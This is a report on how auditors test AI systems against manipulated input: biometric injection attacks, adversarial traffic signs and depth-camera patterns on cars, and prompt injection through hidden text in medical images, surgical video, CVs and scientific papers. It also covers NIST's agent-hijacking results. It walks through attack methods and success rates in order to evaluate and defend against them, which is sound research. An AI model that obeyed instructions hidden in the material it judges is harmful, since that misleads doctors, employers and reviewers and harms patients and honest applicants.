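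The specification distinguishes the false data from the method of getting it into the system. A product might check the data for signs of a deepfake, or check the method by looking for signs of a virtual camera. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, a testing specialist named Allgrove says a robust system should do both. This seems right, because a deepfake detector can't help against a genuine recording of the victim. Deepfake detectors also tend to do worse in real use than in academic tests. NIST's *GenAI*, an evaluation programme, cites a fall in performance of 45–50%.

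The specification doesn't cover testing cryptographic protections, such as secure chips. If a provider relies on a chip to prove that an image came from a real camera, the auditor will need other evidence that the chip works.

The international standard ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Experts in biometrics and information security are writing it together, based on the European text, and it will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

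Laboratories are already offering injection tests before the ISO standard is published. iBeta, a US testing company, began testing against the European specification in 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the ISO standard's planned publication date.

### What does a laboratory certificate leave out?

Companies often advertise "Level 1" or "Level 2" under ISO/IEC 30107-3, but the standard has no levels. The levels come from iBeta's testing programme, as VU Security explains. Because a certificate can sound more general than it is, an auditor should ask for the full report, including the attack types, the number of attempts with each, the phones, the lighting, the threshold and the software version.

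The most obvious omission from a certificate is new types of attack, since it covers only the types that the laboratory chose and the number of possible types keeps growing. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a research dataset with 54 types, 14 physical and 40 digital, and says that narrower datasets have limited how well detectors cope with unfamiliar attacks.

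Even an ordinary software update can be a problem, because ISO warns that slight changes to the hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. A laboratory cannot always check a new version by replaying old recordings, since many systems use extra sensors whose signals are hard to store. Someone may have to present the fakes again, which is slow and expensive, so a provider has a reason to put off retesting. An auditor who finds that the installed version is newer than the certified one should ask what changed and who tested the change.

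The test can also miss alterations aimed at the matcher. The printed eyeglass frames described earlier were designed to confuse a face recognition model, and their wearer is a real, live person. A laboratory could include such frames as an attack type, since the wearer presents them to the camera, but it would have to test the full system, not just the detection software, to find out whether the matcher then recognised the wrong person. If the attacker instead alters the pixels of an uploaded photo, no camera is involved and ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not apply.

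NIST's separate *FATE MORPH* test evaluates software that detects morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces so that both people may match the result. A newer part of the test evaluates whether software can recover the original faces. The results are useful evidence for passport offices, but they don't measure how well a face matcher withstands small adversarial changes.

A remote identity check also has to establish that the identity document is real. Someone with a convincing forged card that shows their own face doesn't need a disguise. Homeland Security tested document checks in the same programme as liveness detection, and Biometric Update calls the results "soberingly poor". An impostor may also simply look like the victim. Biometric Update reports that in the department's first round of face-matching tests, impostors who shared their targets' demographic traits succeeded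 ten times as often as random ones. Neither attacker presents a fake face, so a liveness certificate doesn't help in judging the risk from them.

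## How are driver-assistance and self-driving systems tested?

Unlike a face check, which gives one answer about one person, a car's software analyses the road many times a second, so one wrong answer may not affect how the car drives. But a small error can also lead to a dangerous one, for instance if the car misjudges a distance and brakes hard on a motorway. Researchers have tested most published attacks only on the model that recognises signs or estimates distances, so an auditor must still work out how the whole car would respond.

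The danger also depends on how much of the driving the car does. On the usual 0-to-5 scale of automation, a level 2 car steers and controls its speed in some situations, while the driver remains responsible for everything else. A level 4 car needs no human help in the situations it is built for, according to *Automated driving as an AI application area* from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Misreading a speed limit sign is a nuisance if the car only displays the limit on the dashboard, but it could kill someone if the car sets its own speed.

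### From the camera to the brakes

Cars can carry cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on systems that use these sensors, including sign readers, lane detectors, infrared pedestrian detectors and lidar-based object detectors. In the design it describes, software first cleans and synchronises the sensor data, and models then detect, classify and track objects. The results go to the software that plans the route and controls the car. An error can disappear or grow at any of these steps.

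Many digital attacks fail when captured through a camera, but the camera can also introduce errors that a person at the roadside would not see. Gupta and Passerone describe one attack that exploits the way cameras record images and is invisible to people. Another works only at night, in the car's own headlights. A tester who used daylight photographs would miss both.

A detector then finds the objects in the picture, and a separate classifier may decide what each one is. An attack designed for the classifier can fail because the detector crops a sign differently than the attacker expected. But if the detector misses a pedestrian, the later steps may receive no information about that person.

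Tracking software compares each frame with earlier ones, so it tends to filter out brief errors. It can ignore a label that appears for a thirtieth of a second, and it can keep tracking a cyclist whom the detector loses for a moment. But if an error lasts long enough for the tracker to accept it, the car may keep reacting to a false object after the detector has stopped reporting it.

Other sensors may contradict the camera, although radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign. Designers have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. An attacker who deceives one sensor can cause needless braking if the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, or hide a real obstacle if the car waits for two sensors to agree. Sensors may also agree when one of them has been deceived. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that feeds lidar false data consistent with the camera's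 picture. The attack's inventors tested it on three lidar-only designs and on five models that combine lidar with cameras.

The planning software may also make an error harmless. A car that misses a stop sign will still stop if the car ahead of it stops. In lane keeping, however, errors can build up, because a car that steers slightly wrong gets a different view of the road in the next frame. Errors can also pass from one step of the system to the next. In the 2025 study *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, researchers fed false distance estimates through a complete research driving system, which then missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

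Speed matters most at the braking stage. If a car recognises an obstacle half a second late, it travels an extra 7 metres at 50 km/h but only about 1 metre at 8 km/h. A delay that seems harmless in a slow test could therefore cause a collision in traffic.

### What can each test setting show?

Researchers test these systems on stored images, in simulators, on closed tracks and in production cars. Track tests can use production cars, but many use research vehicles running software that no customer has.

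| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Digital images | How often a model fails on thousands of inputs under exactly the same attack | Whether the attack survives the camera, or whether the car would react |
| Simulation | How an error affects tracking, planning and braking, including in crashes | Whether real light, sensors and vehicles behave like the simulated ones |
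| Closed track | Whether a physical attack works with real sensors and a moving vehicle | How often it would work in the traffic, weather and places left out of the test |
| Production car | Whether the product that people drive makes the error | Usually, which part of the system caused or prevented the error |

Simulation is the cheapest way to study the whole chain. A tester can repeat an approach to a junction hundreds of times and change only the angle of the sun. But the results are only as reliable as the models of the camera and the scene. Gupta and Passerone cite a camouflage pattern that misled vehicle detectors in a customised version of the driving simulator CARLA. This result is good evidence about how those detectors behave in CARLA, and a reason to test the pattern on a track.

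An outside tester of a production car sees the dashboard and the car's movements, but normally not the output of its sign-reading model. If the right speed limit appears despite an altered sign, the model may have resisted the attack, or the car may have taken the limit from a map. The manufacturer could find out which from its logs. An auditor without access to them could conclude that the car withstood the attack on that occasion, but not that the model is robust.

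It makes sense to use digital tests and simulation to find the worst cases, then repeat a sample of them on a track with the production version. If the simulator predicts the track results badly, the auditor should give much less weight to the hundreds of simulated cases that nobody repeated.

### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. The researchers altered speed limit signs without access to the system's internals and reported that the signs consistently misled it in real driving. The experiment showed that the threat was real, but it could not show how common the weakness was across the market.

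The best public evidence on that question is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They tested other researchers' published attacks on four production car models. All the attacks in the car tests were meant to hide a sign from the car.

Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded (6.67%), compared with 51.6% in the original papers. The two successes show that a published attack can work on a car that people can buy, but a result for one model is weak evidence of how another would respond.

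Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a feature they call spatial memorisation, which they found to be common in commercial systems. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past the sign's location. Recognising the sign once during the approach can be enough, so an attack that hides it in most frames can fail completely on the road, even though it looks like a success in an academic paper.

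A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let h be the chance that the attack hides the sign in one frame, and n the number of frames in which the sign is visible. If the frames were independent of one another, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach would be

hⁿ

Suppose the attack hides the sign in 95% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second for two seconds. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Real frames are not independent, because an attack that works from 20 metres away will probably still work from 19.5 metres. If every frame in an approach gave the same result, the attack would succeed in 95% of approaches. The true figure would lie between these extremes, and a tester can find it only by measuring whole approaches.

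The same memory makes a car more vulnerable to false signs. If a harmless-looking object has a 5% chance of being detected as a speed limit sign in each frame, and the frames are independent, it has a 95% chance of being detected as one at least once in 60 frames. Requiring several matching detections before the car accepts a sign would make it harder to fool with false signs, but would also make real signs easier to hide. The low success rate for hiding signs therefore doesn't show that false signs are a minor threat. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that make a sign-recognition model mistake a pattern for a real sign while people see nothing suspicious.

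Memory may not account for the whole gap. Outsiders cannot inspect a car manufacturer's model, so researchers design their attacks on other models, and attacks often work less well on a model they were not designed for. An attacker who obtained the car's own software might do better than 6.67%.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) in a sunny rooftop car park and made three runs for each combination. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. A few of the 28 failed combinations could have involved attacks like this, though it's unlikely that many did.

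The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph, so the slower car gets about six times as many frames to recognise the sign. But vibration and blur may make an attack less effective at 30 mph. Nobody can correct for these effects by calculation, so an auditor would want tests at the speeds the sign is meant for, as well as at night and in rain.

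The study suggests that testers of a car's sign reader should calculate the attack success rate per approach to a sign rather than per image. A hiding attack should count as successful only if the car drives past without ever recognising the sign. If the car also controls its speed, the tester should record whether it slowed down in time.

### When the car misjudges distance

Some cars and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. With the distance between the cameras written as B, the focal length in pixels as F, and the shift between the two images in pixels as d, the distance to the object is

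distance = F × B / d

Suppose a stereo system's two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the software measures 12 pixels instead, it will place the object at 25 metres. The same two-pixel error would place an object 6 metres away at 5.8 metres. Tests at short range can therefore make the system look more reliable than it is at the distances where a fast car has to start braking.

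To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images. Repeating patterns cause trouble because several points look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the problem in terms of a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when point x in the left image looks like the point d pixels away in the right one. The software picks the shift with the lowest cost. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

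C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

so the software has several almost equally good answers, most of them wrong.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers at that university and two in Japan found this weakness in a range of sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a repeating pattern onto a vehicle. The system in the car behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team used both simulations and a real vehicle at the University of Florida's closed test site.

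The work was due to appear at ACM CCS, a leading security conference, in November 2026. The university's announcement doesn't name the products or give error rates for each, so it supports the claim that the weakness is widespread better than any claim about a particular car. It also doesn't say outright that the test vehicle braked.

*DepthVanish* suggests that the effect does not always occur easily. When its researchers simply repeated a pattern within a limited area, the system still estimated a distance of 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. They needed a more elaborate design to cause large errors, and the errors were smaller in physical tests than in digital ones. The Florida team, by contrast, reports that a small pattern can be enough. The two results could both be right if systems differ in how they choose between similar matches, in which case each product would need its own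 tests.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. An auditor can therefore look for sudden, implausible changes in distance in recordings of normal driving. These recordings show how often the error occurs by accident, but an attacker could choose a worse pattern than any fence.

Her team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repetition and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, they changed the models themselves because she prefers fixing the cause to training on more examples of bad patterns. A tester should attack these defences adaptively and check that they don't make the system ignore real obstacles with stripes on them.

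Two cameras do not by themselves give a car a backup, because both views feed a single distance estimate and one bad view can spoil it. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers tampered with one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. In the affected part of the picture, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, when the real surface was 21 metres away. Lidar or radar would be a more independent check, if the car handles disagreement between the sensors sensibly.

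### What do vehicle rules require?

The AI Act's rules on attacks don't apply directly to type-approved cars, so the main cybersecurity requirements come from vehicle law, chiefly UN Regulation No. 155. According to Audi (2025), the UN rules have covered new registrations of already approved vehicle types since 1 July 2024, and a similar Chinese standard will cover them from 1 January 2028. To comply, Audi runs one management system for cybersecurity and another for software updates.

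A manufacturer's management system gives an auditor a place to look for its list of threats and the tests it carried out, but does not show that the car recognises an altered stop sign. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that Regulation 155 does not consider aspects specific to AI. In slides, BSI (2023) likewise described important automotive regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features. Type approval under these rules is therefore weak evidence that a car resists manipulated sensor input, unless the manufacturer chose to test for it.

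Safety standards leave a similar gap. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites work finding that neither standard adequately addresses the safety problems specific to AI in cars.

### A trial audit in Germany

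BSI began working on this gap in 2020 with a case study on traffic-sign recognition. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) sets out methods and measures for testing such systems against both natural disturbances and attacks. BSI then joined the car-parts maker ZF and TÜViT, a German testing company, in the AIMobilityAuditPrep project. Alagarswamy and colleagues, who come from all three organisations, report that the project produced 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles.

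One set of audit requirements is graded by risk level on the existing ISO 26262 scale, and three of the requirements have been tried on a traffic-sign classifier. For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the test conditions, describes the procedure, and gives a pass or fail verdict.

The first requirement was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The team set a pass mark of more than 90% accuracy and chose heavy rain as the worst case. The classifier failed, with about 79% accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated rain. With a digital attack instead of rain, accuracy fell to about 21%. The classifier met the other two requirements. One was that the training and test data be independent, which the team checked in the documents and code. To check the other, they used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the model, and confirmed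 on 60 images per class that the model relied mainly on the sign itself.

This is one of the few public examples of an audit with a pass mark and a negative verdict. However, its results don't measure how cars perform on the road, because the team trained the classifier for the exercise on a public dataset of German traffic signs and tested it without the detector that would normally find the signs. The team also presents the 90% threshold as an example that experts would have to justify for a real product.

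The attack's perturbation budget was 0.3, with no unit given. If that was a limit per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by about 77 brightness levels, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A driver would probably notice a sign altered that much. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test, and recommend testing real hardware and commercial systems next.

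BSI calls the project a first step towards a Technical Guideline and has a joint working group with the association of German inspection companies. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, is meant to produce concrete test criteria, according to the trade news site B2B Cyber Security. BSI has since published a draft of A5, a general framework for auditing AI, which was open for comments until 31 August 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026). A5 is for providers and operators of AI in general, so a car manufacturer would still need criteria for speeds, weather, sensors and the number of approaches to test.

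## How are medical, hiring and credit systems tested?

Hospitals, employers and lenders mostly receive files and forms, whereas a car's cameras film whatever is on the road. In hiring and lending, the files and forms usually come from the person who wants a favourable decision. The ways an attacker could alter the input, and what has to stay plausible, depend on whether it is an image, a text or a table of data.

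Many newer products contain a language model, which reads its instructions and the material it judges as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore place text in the input that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Much of the recent public testing of medical and hiring systems concerns this attack.

### Medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals often receive images from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, and may send them to an outside AI company. Patients seldom get a chance to edit their own scans, but an insider or intruder could alter a file at any of these points. The altered image would still have to look to a doctor like an ordinary scan of that patient.

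Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote about adversarial attacks on medical AI in *Science* in 2019, when the main worry was that small pixel changes would cause an image classifier to make mistakes. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text, have an additional weakness because they can read words inside an image and may follow them as instructions.

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether an added instruction could make four general-purpose models report that a cancerous organ looked healthy. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and photographs of skin. Each model was asked to describe each image, first without the instruction and then with it. They made 594 attacks, putting the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it.

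| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Published attack success rate | Share of detected cancers lost (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The published success rate is roughly the rise in the share of missed cancers. The last column estimates the rate as image benchmarks usually calculate it, counting only cancers that the model detected before the attack. This estimate assumes that no attack helped a model find a cancer it had missed. GPT-4o looks much worse than Reka Core on the published measure, but the two are level on the estimated one.

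Some of the added text was large and easy to read. Clusmann and colleagues also tried faint and tiny text, which they describe as not obvious to human observers, and it worked about as well on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of cancers without an attack, 69% with large text and 14% with faint text. The lower rate with faint text is odd, and it shows how uncertain figures from 18 patients are.

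Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The same instruction did not help the other three models, and neither did having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer.

The tested models were general-purpose models from 2024, not medical products. All 18 images showed cancers that looked highly suspicious, yet the models missed 17% to 41% of them even without an attack, so they were not ready to work unsupervised. Because every image showed a cancer, the test couldn't measure whether an attack would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

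A later study of surgical video did test errors in both directions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips with eight kinds of task, such as spotting bleeding or a gauze sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, answered 80% correctly on unaltered clips. Its accuracy fell to 50% when misleading text stayed on screen throughout, and to 71–73% when the text appeared only briefly at the start or end. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65% to 24% with text throughout.

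The researchers then disguised the text as ordinary device information in a test on ten clips that showed bleeding. o4-mini detected the bleeding 50% of the time with either the disguised or the obvious text, compared with 80% without an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected it 93% of the time with the disguised text and 77% with the obvious text. On ten clips without bleeding, text that falsely indicated bleeding reduced the accuracy of another model, Qwen 2.5-VL, from 70% to 3%. A false alarm could also do harm if a surgeon acted on it during an operation.

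Zhang, Qadir and colleagues assume an attacker who can get between the endoscope's equipment and the model. That attacker might also be able to freeze or replace the video, so a hospital would need to protect the connection even if its model ignored all on-screen text.

Both studies' findings apply little to a conventional classifier that only sorts scans into urgent and non-urgent, because such a classifier cannot follow written instructions. Testing it requires altered pixels, as in the image benchmarks. An auditor therefore has to find out what kind of model a product contains before choosing the attacks.

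### Hidden text in CVs

The text that software extracts from a CV file can differ from the page that people see. The applicant controls the whole file, so they can attack the hiring system without breaking into it. The visible page still has to look normal to a recruiter, and the applicant may have to defend any false qualifications in an interview.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening. The detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the collection with the longest history, the flagged share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

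The researchers call 1% a conservative lower bound, but the true figure could be lower or higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 86% of the flagged CVs were real cases, which would reduce the rate to 0.9%. They also read 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as harmless and found no hidden text. But a sample of 100 can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed CVs, which would be more cases than they detected.

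More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, work experience or phrases from the job advert, but no instructions. Applicants were already using this trick in 2019. In the newer of the two collections, only about one CV in 900 had a hidden instruction. Software that looks for instructions therefore misses most manipulated CVs. Two general-purpose detectors, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, found 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs in a test set. A third, DataSentinel, found 87%, but over 99% of its alarms were false.

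Companies' own estimates of how many CVs contain tricks or hidden text vary. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of those it scanned with AI. ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming told The Independent that the share across all its CVs was probably a "single digit percentage". The companies may be counting different things, since harmless formatting can leave invisible text in a CV.

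### Does hidden text change the ranking?

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten invented CVs for an IT support job. When all ten applicants were equally qualified, adding one sentence to a CV raised it about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, a sentence of praise raised it 0.6 places on average, and a direct instruction raised it 2.4.

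The advantage of hiding an instruction in a CV shrank as more applicants did it, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it nearly disappeared once about eight of the ten did. If only 1% of real CVs contain hidden text, most employers have few applicants using it, which is when it works best. It sometimes worked even against better-qualified competitors. In pools where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, an instruction raised one of the less experienced applicants by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2.

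Baxi and colleagues count any rise in an applicant's rank as a success, even from ninth place to eighth. An employer who interviews three people would want to know how often the attack moves an applicant into the top three.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve set-ups, some of which used the same model with different settings, on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. The models labelled each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the candidate moved up at least one category.

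Hidden keywords worked between 6.6% and 22.5% of the time in ten of the twelve set-ups. Text that misrepresented the job's requirements worked between 33% and 99.5% of the time. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time when it did minimal reasoning before answering, but about 20% of the time when it reasoned at length. A provider that reduced reasoning to save money could therefore make its product far easier to manipulate without changing the model.

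Adding keywords is the most common trick in real CVs, but it was the least effective in these tests. This may be because the tests gave the whole CV to a language model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that many products first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, then match keywords against the job advert. Sorting may drop instructions, while hidden skills go straight into the comparison. If so, testing the language model alone overestimates the danger from instructions and underestimates the danger from keywords.

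Defences can harm honest applicants. Mu and colleagues added a rule telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. This reduced attack success by 10.1 percentage points but increased false rejections by 12.5 points. If that increase applied to all honest applicants, then in a pool of 1,000 with ten manipulated CVs, the rule would stop about one manipulation and wrongly reject about 124 more people. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions did somewhat better, reducing attack success by 15.4 points and increasing false rejections by 10.4 points.

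*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests a defence that puts the CV's text between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. In a simulation with 104 invented documents, the defence stopped every attack, while filtering out suspicious text without the markers left 16.7% of attacks effective. But the simulated model was a simple program that looked for instructions only outside the markers, so, unlike a real language model, it could not have obeyed anything inside them.

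Barach's scoring method is more useful because it compares each manipulated CV with its unmanipulated version, so a strong CV that would have done well anyway does not automatically count as a successful attack.

Evidence from real job searches is anecdotal. One graduate told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Star) that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal CV, and six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Nobody knows how many of those employers used AI, or whether they would have invited her anyway. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say such tricks don't influence hiring software, but recruiters might not notice a trick that worked.

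### Evidence from peer review

Scientists who submit papers, like job applicants, control the document, want a favourable verdict and need human readers to notice nothing odd. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how readers discovered in mid-2025 that some scientists had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Researchers have since tested this trick on far more documents than most CV studies used.

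Tests of hidden instructions in papers have produced different results, partly because AI reviewers often rate papers highly without them. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many of the models already accepted over 95% of papers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. A simple test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) showed no clear benefit because the model praised the paper even without the instruction.

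In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hidden instructions only on papers that the model had first rated below 8 out of 10. Across 898 papers and 12 models, they found that the instructions raised a substantial share of these low-scoring papers to an acceptance-level rating, though results differed widely between model families.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) used 180 medical manuscripts to test four commercial chatbots against hidden text that argued for the opposite of the model's first verdict. In a further round, they warned the chatbots to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. The table gives the total results for each direction of attack.

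| First verdict and attack | Cases | Verdict changed | Verdict changed despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept; hidden text urged rejection | 643 | 550 (85.5%) | 522 (81.2%) |
| Reject; hidden text urged acceptance | 77 | 58 (75.3%) | 31 (40.3%) |
| Both | 720 | 608 (84.4%) | 553 (76.8%) |

Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning the chatbots does not meaningfully reduce the problem. That is true for all cases combined, but the warning cut the success rate almost in half for turning a rejection into an acceptance, which is the only change an author would want. This finding is tentative because it rests on 77 cases. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so some verdicts might have changed without any hidden text.

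Detecting the hidden text did not always protect a model from it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 flagged the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99.4%. A test that measured only detection would have missed the changed verdicts.

### One attempt or twenty-five?

Most of these studies report the success of a single attempt, but a language model can respond differently to the same input each time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US government's NIST in January 2025, examined the effect of repeating an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker hijacks an agent by putting instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read.

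NIST tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. Researchers who used adaptive attacks on image classifiers likewise found that testing only with existing attacks can understate a system's vulnerability.

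For five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, the chance of at least one success would be 82% after two attempts and nearly 100% after 25. The measured rate was 80%, so the tasks were not equally easy, and some attacks kept failing however often the testers tried. NIST recommends reporting results for each task, since an average can combine sending a harmless email with stealing someone's files.

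A job applicant can also try repeatedly by sending the same CV to many employers, but each attempt risks discovery. If each employer had a 10% chance of noticing hidden text, independently of the others, the chance that none of 25 employers would notice it would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. One recruiter told The New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates who used it.

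NIST later helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against every model, but this does not show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testing a stronger product with attacks developed on a weak model could therefore make it look safer than it is.

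### Credit applications and other tables

A credit application reaches the model as a row in a table, with fields such as age, income and loan amount. The applicant can choose the amount and the repayment period and may lie about income, but normally can't edit the payment history held by a credit bureau. A dishonest broker or bank employee may be able to change more. The row has to pass the lender's checks, and an employee may compare it with payslips or bank statements.

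A perturbation budget that lets each value change separately makes little sense for tabular data, because the fields have to be consistent with each other. For example, a €12,000 loan repaid over 36 months has a monthly payment of about €333, ignoring interest. An attack that lowers the payment to €250 without changing the loan amount or term produces an impossible row. That row might change the model's output, but nobody could submit it if the bank's form calculated the payment, so a test that counted it would exaggerate the danger.

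The size of a change is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Changing the stated purpose of a loan takes a few seconds, while backing up a false income may take a forged payslip. A tester can therefore replace the perturbation budget with a cost budget. If cᵢ is the cost of changing field i by δᵢ, and B is the most the attacker will spend, the total has to satisfy

Σ cᵢ(δᵢ) ≤ B

Fields that the attacker cannot change have an infinite cost, and the altered row must still obey the rules that connect the fields. Suppose that free changes win approval for 2% of the applications that a lender should refuse, and that spending €300 raises this to 30%. If a fraudulent loan brings in €5,000, the €300 would do little to deter an attacker. Such costs are partly guesswork, so it makes sense to report results for several budgets.

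The tester must also distinguish deception from an honest change. Someone who asks for a smaller loan and gets it has not fooled the model, because a smaller loan may be easier to repay. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody knows for certain whether an applicant would have repaid a different loan.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) compares more than 200 deep-learning models for tabular data in five scenarios from finance, healthcare and security. The benchmark uses CAA, a constrained attack that combines gradient-based and search methods. Its data are real datasets supplemented with hundreds of thousands of realistic synthetic rows. Simonetto also adapted seven defence methods from work on images and published the trained models so that others can attack them.

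The benchmark is useful for comparing defences, but it covers research models, not lenders' products. A lender may use a simpler scoring formula or decision trees, and the results for deep learning may not apply to those. The benchmark's attack success rates also can't account for manual checks, such as an employee asking to see a payslip.

### Products in use

There are few public tests of medical, hiring or credit systems in use, with their human reviewers and other checks in place. Medical device manufacturers may have unpublished results, since the FDA's draft guidance tells them to consider model evasion. The published medical studies used general-purpose models without a doctor checking the answers, and the CV studies used models without a recruiter.

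Human reviewers could change the results considerably. A recruiter who reads the top ten CVs may notice that one doesn't belong there, but will probably never see the honest applicant it pushed down to eleventh.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had real CVs and worked with the company that collected them, but they did not test whether hidden text influenced live screening because they did not want to harm applicants or interfere with the company's systems. Their data also did not show who had been shortlisted.

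*Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the fairness of a hiring process in use, but not its resistance to attack. At Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, analysts search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and then draw up shortlists. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people. Someone testing attacks there could therefore see that a manipulated CV had risen in the ranking, but would struggle to find out why.

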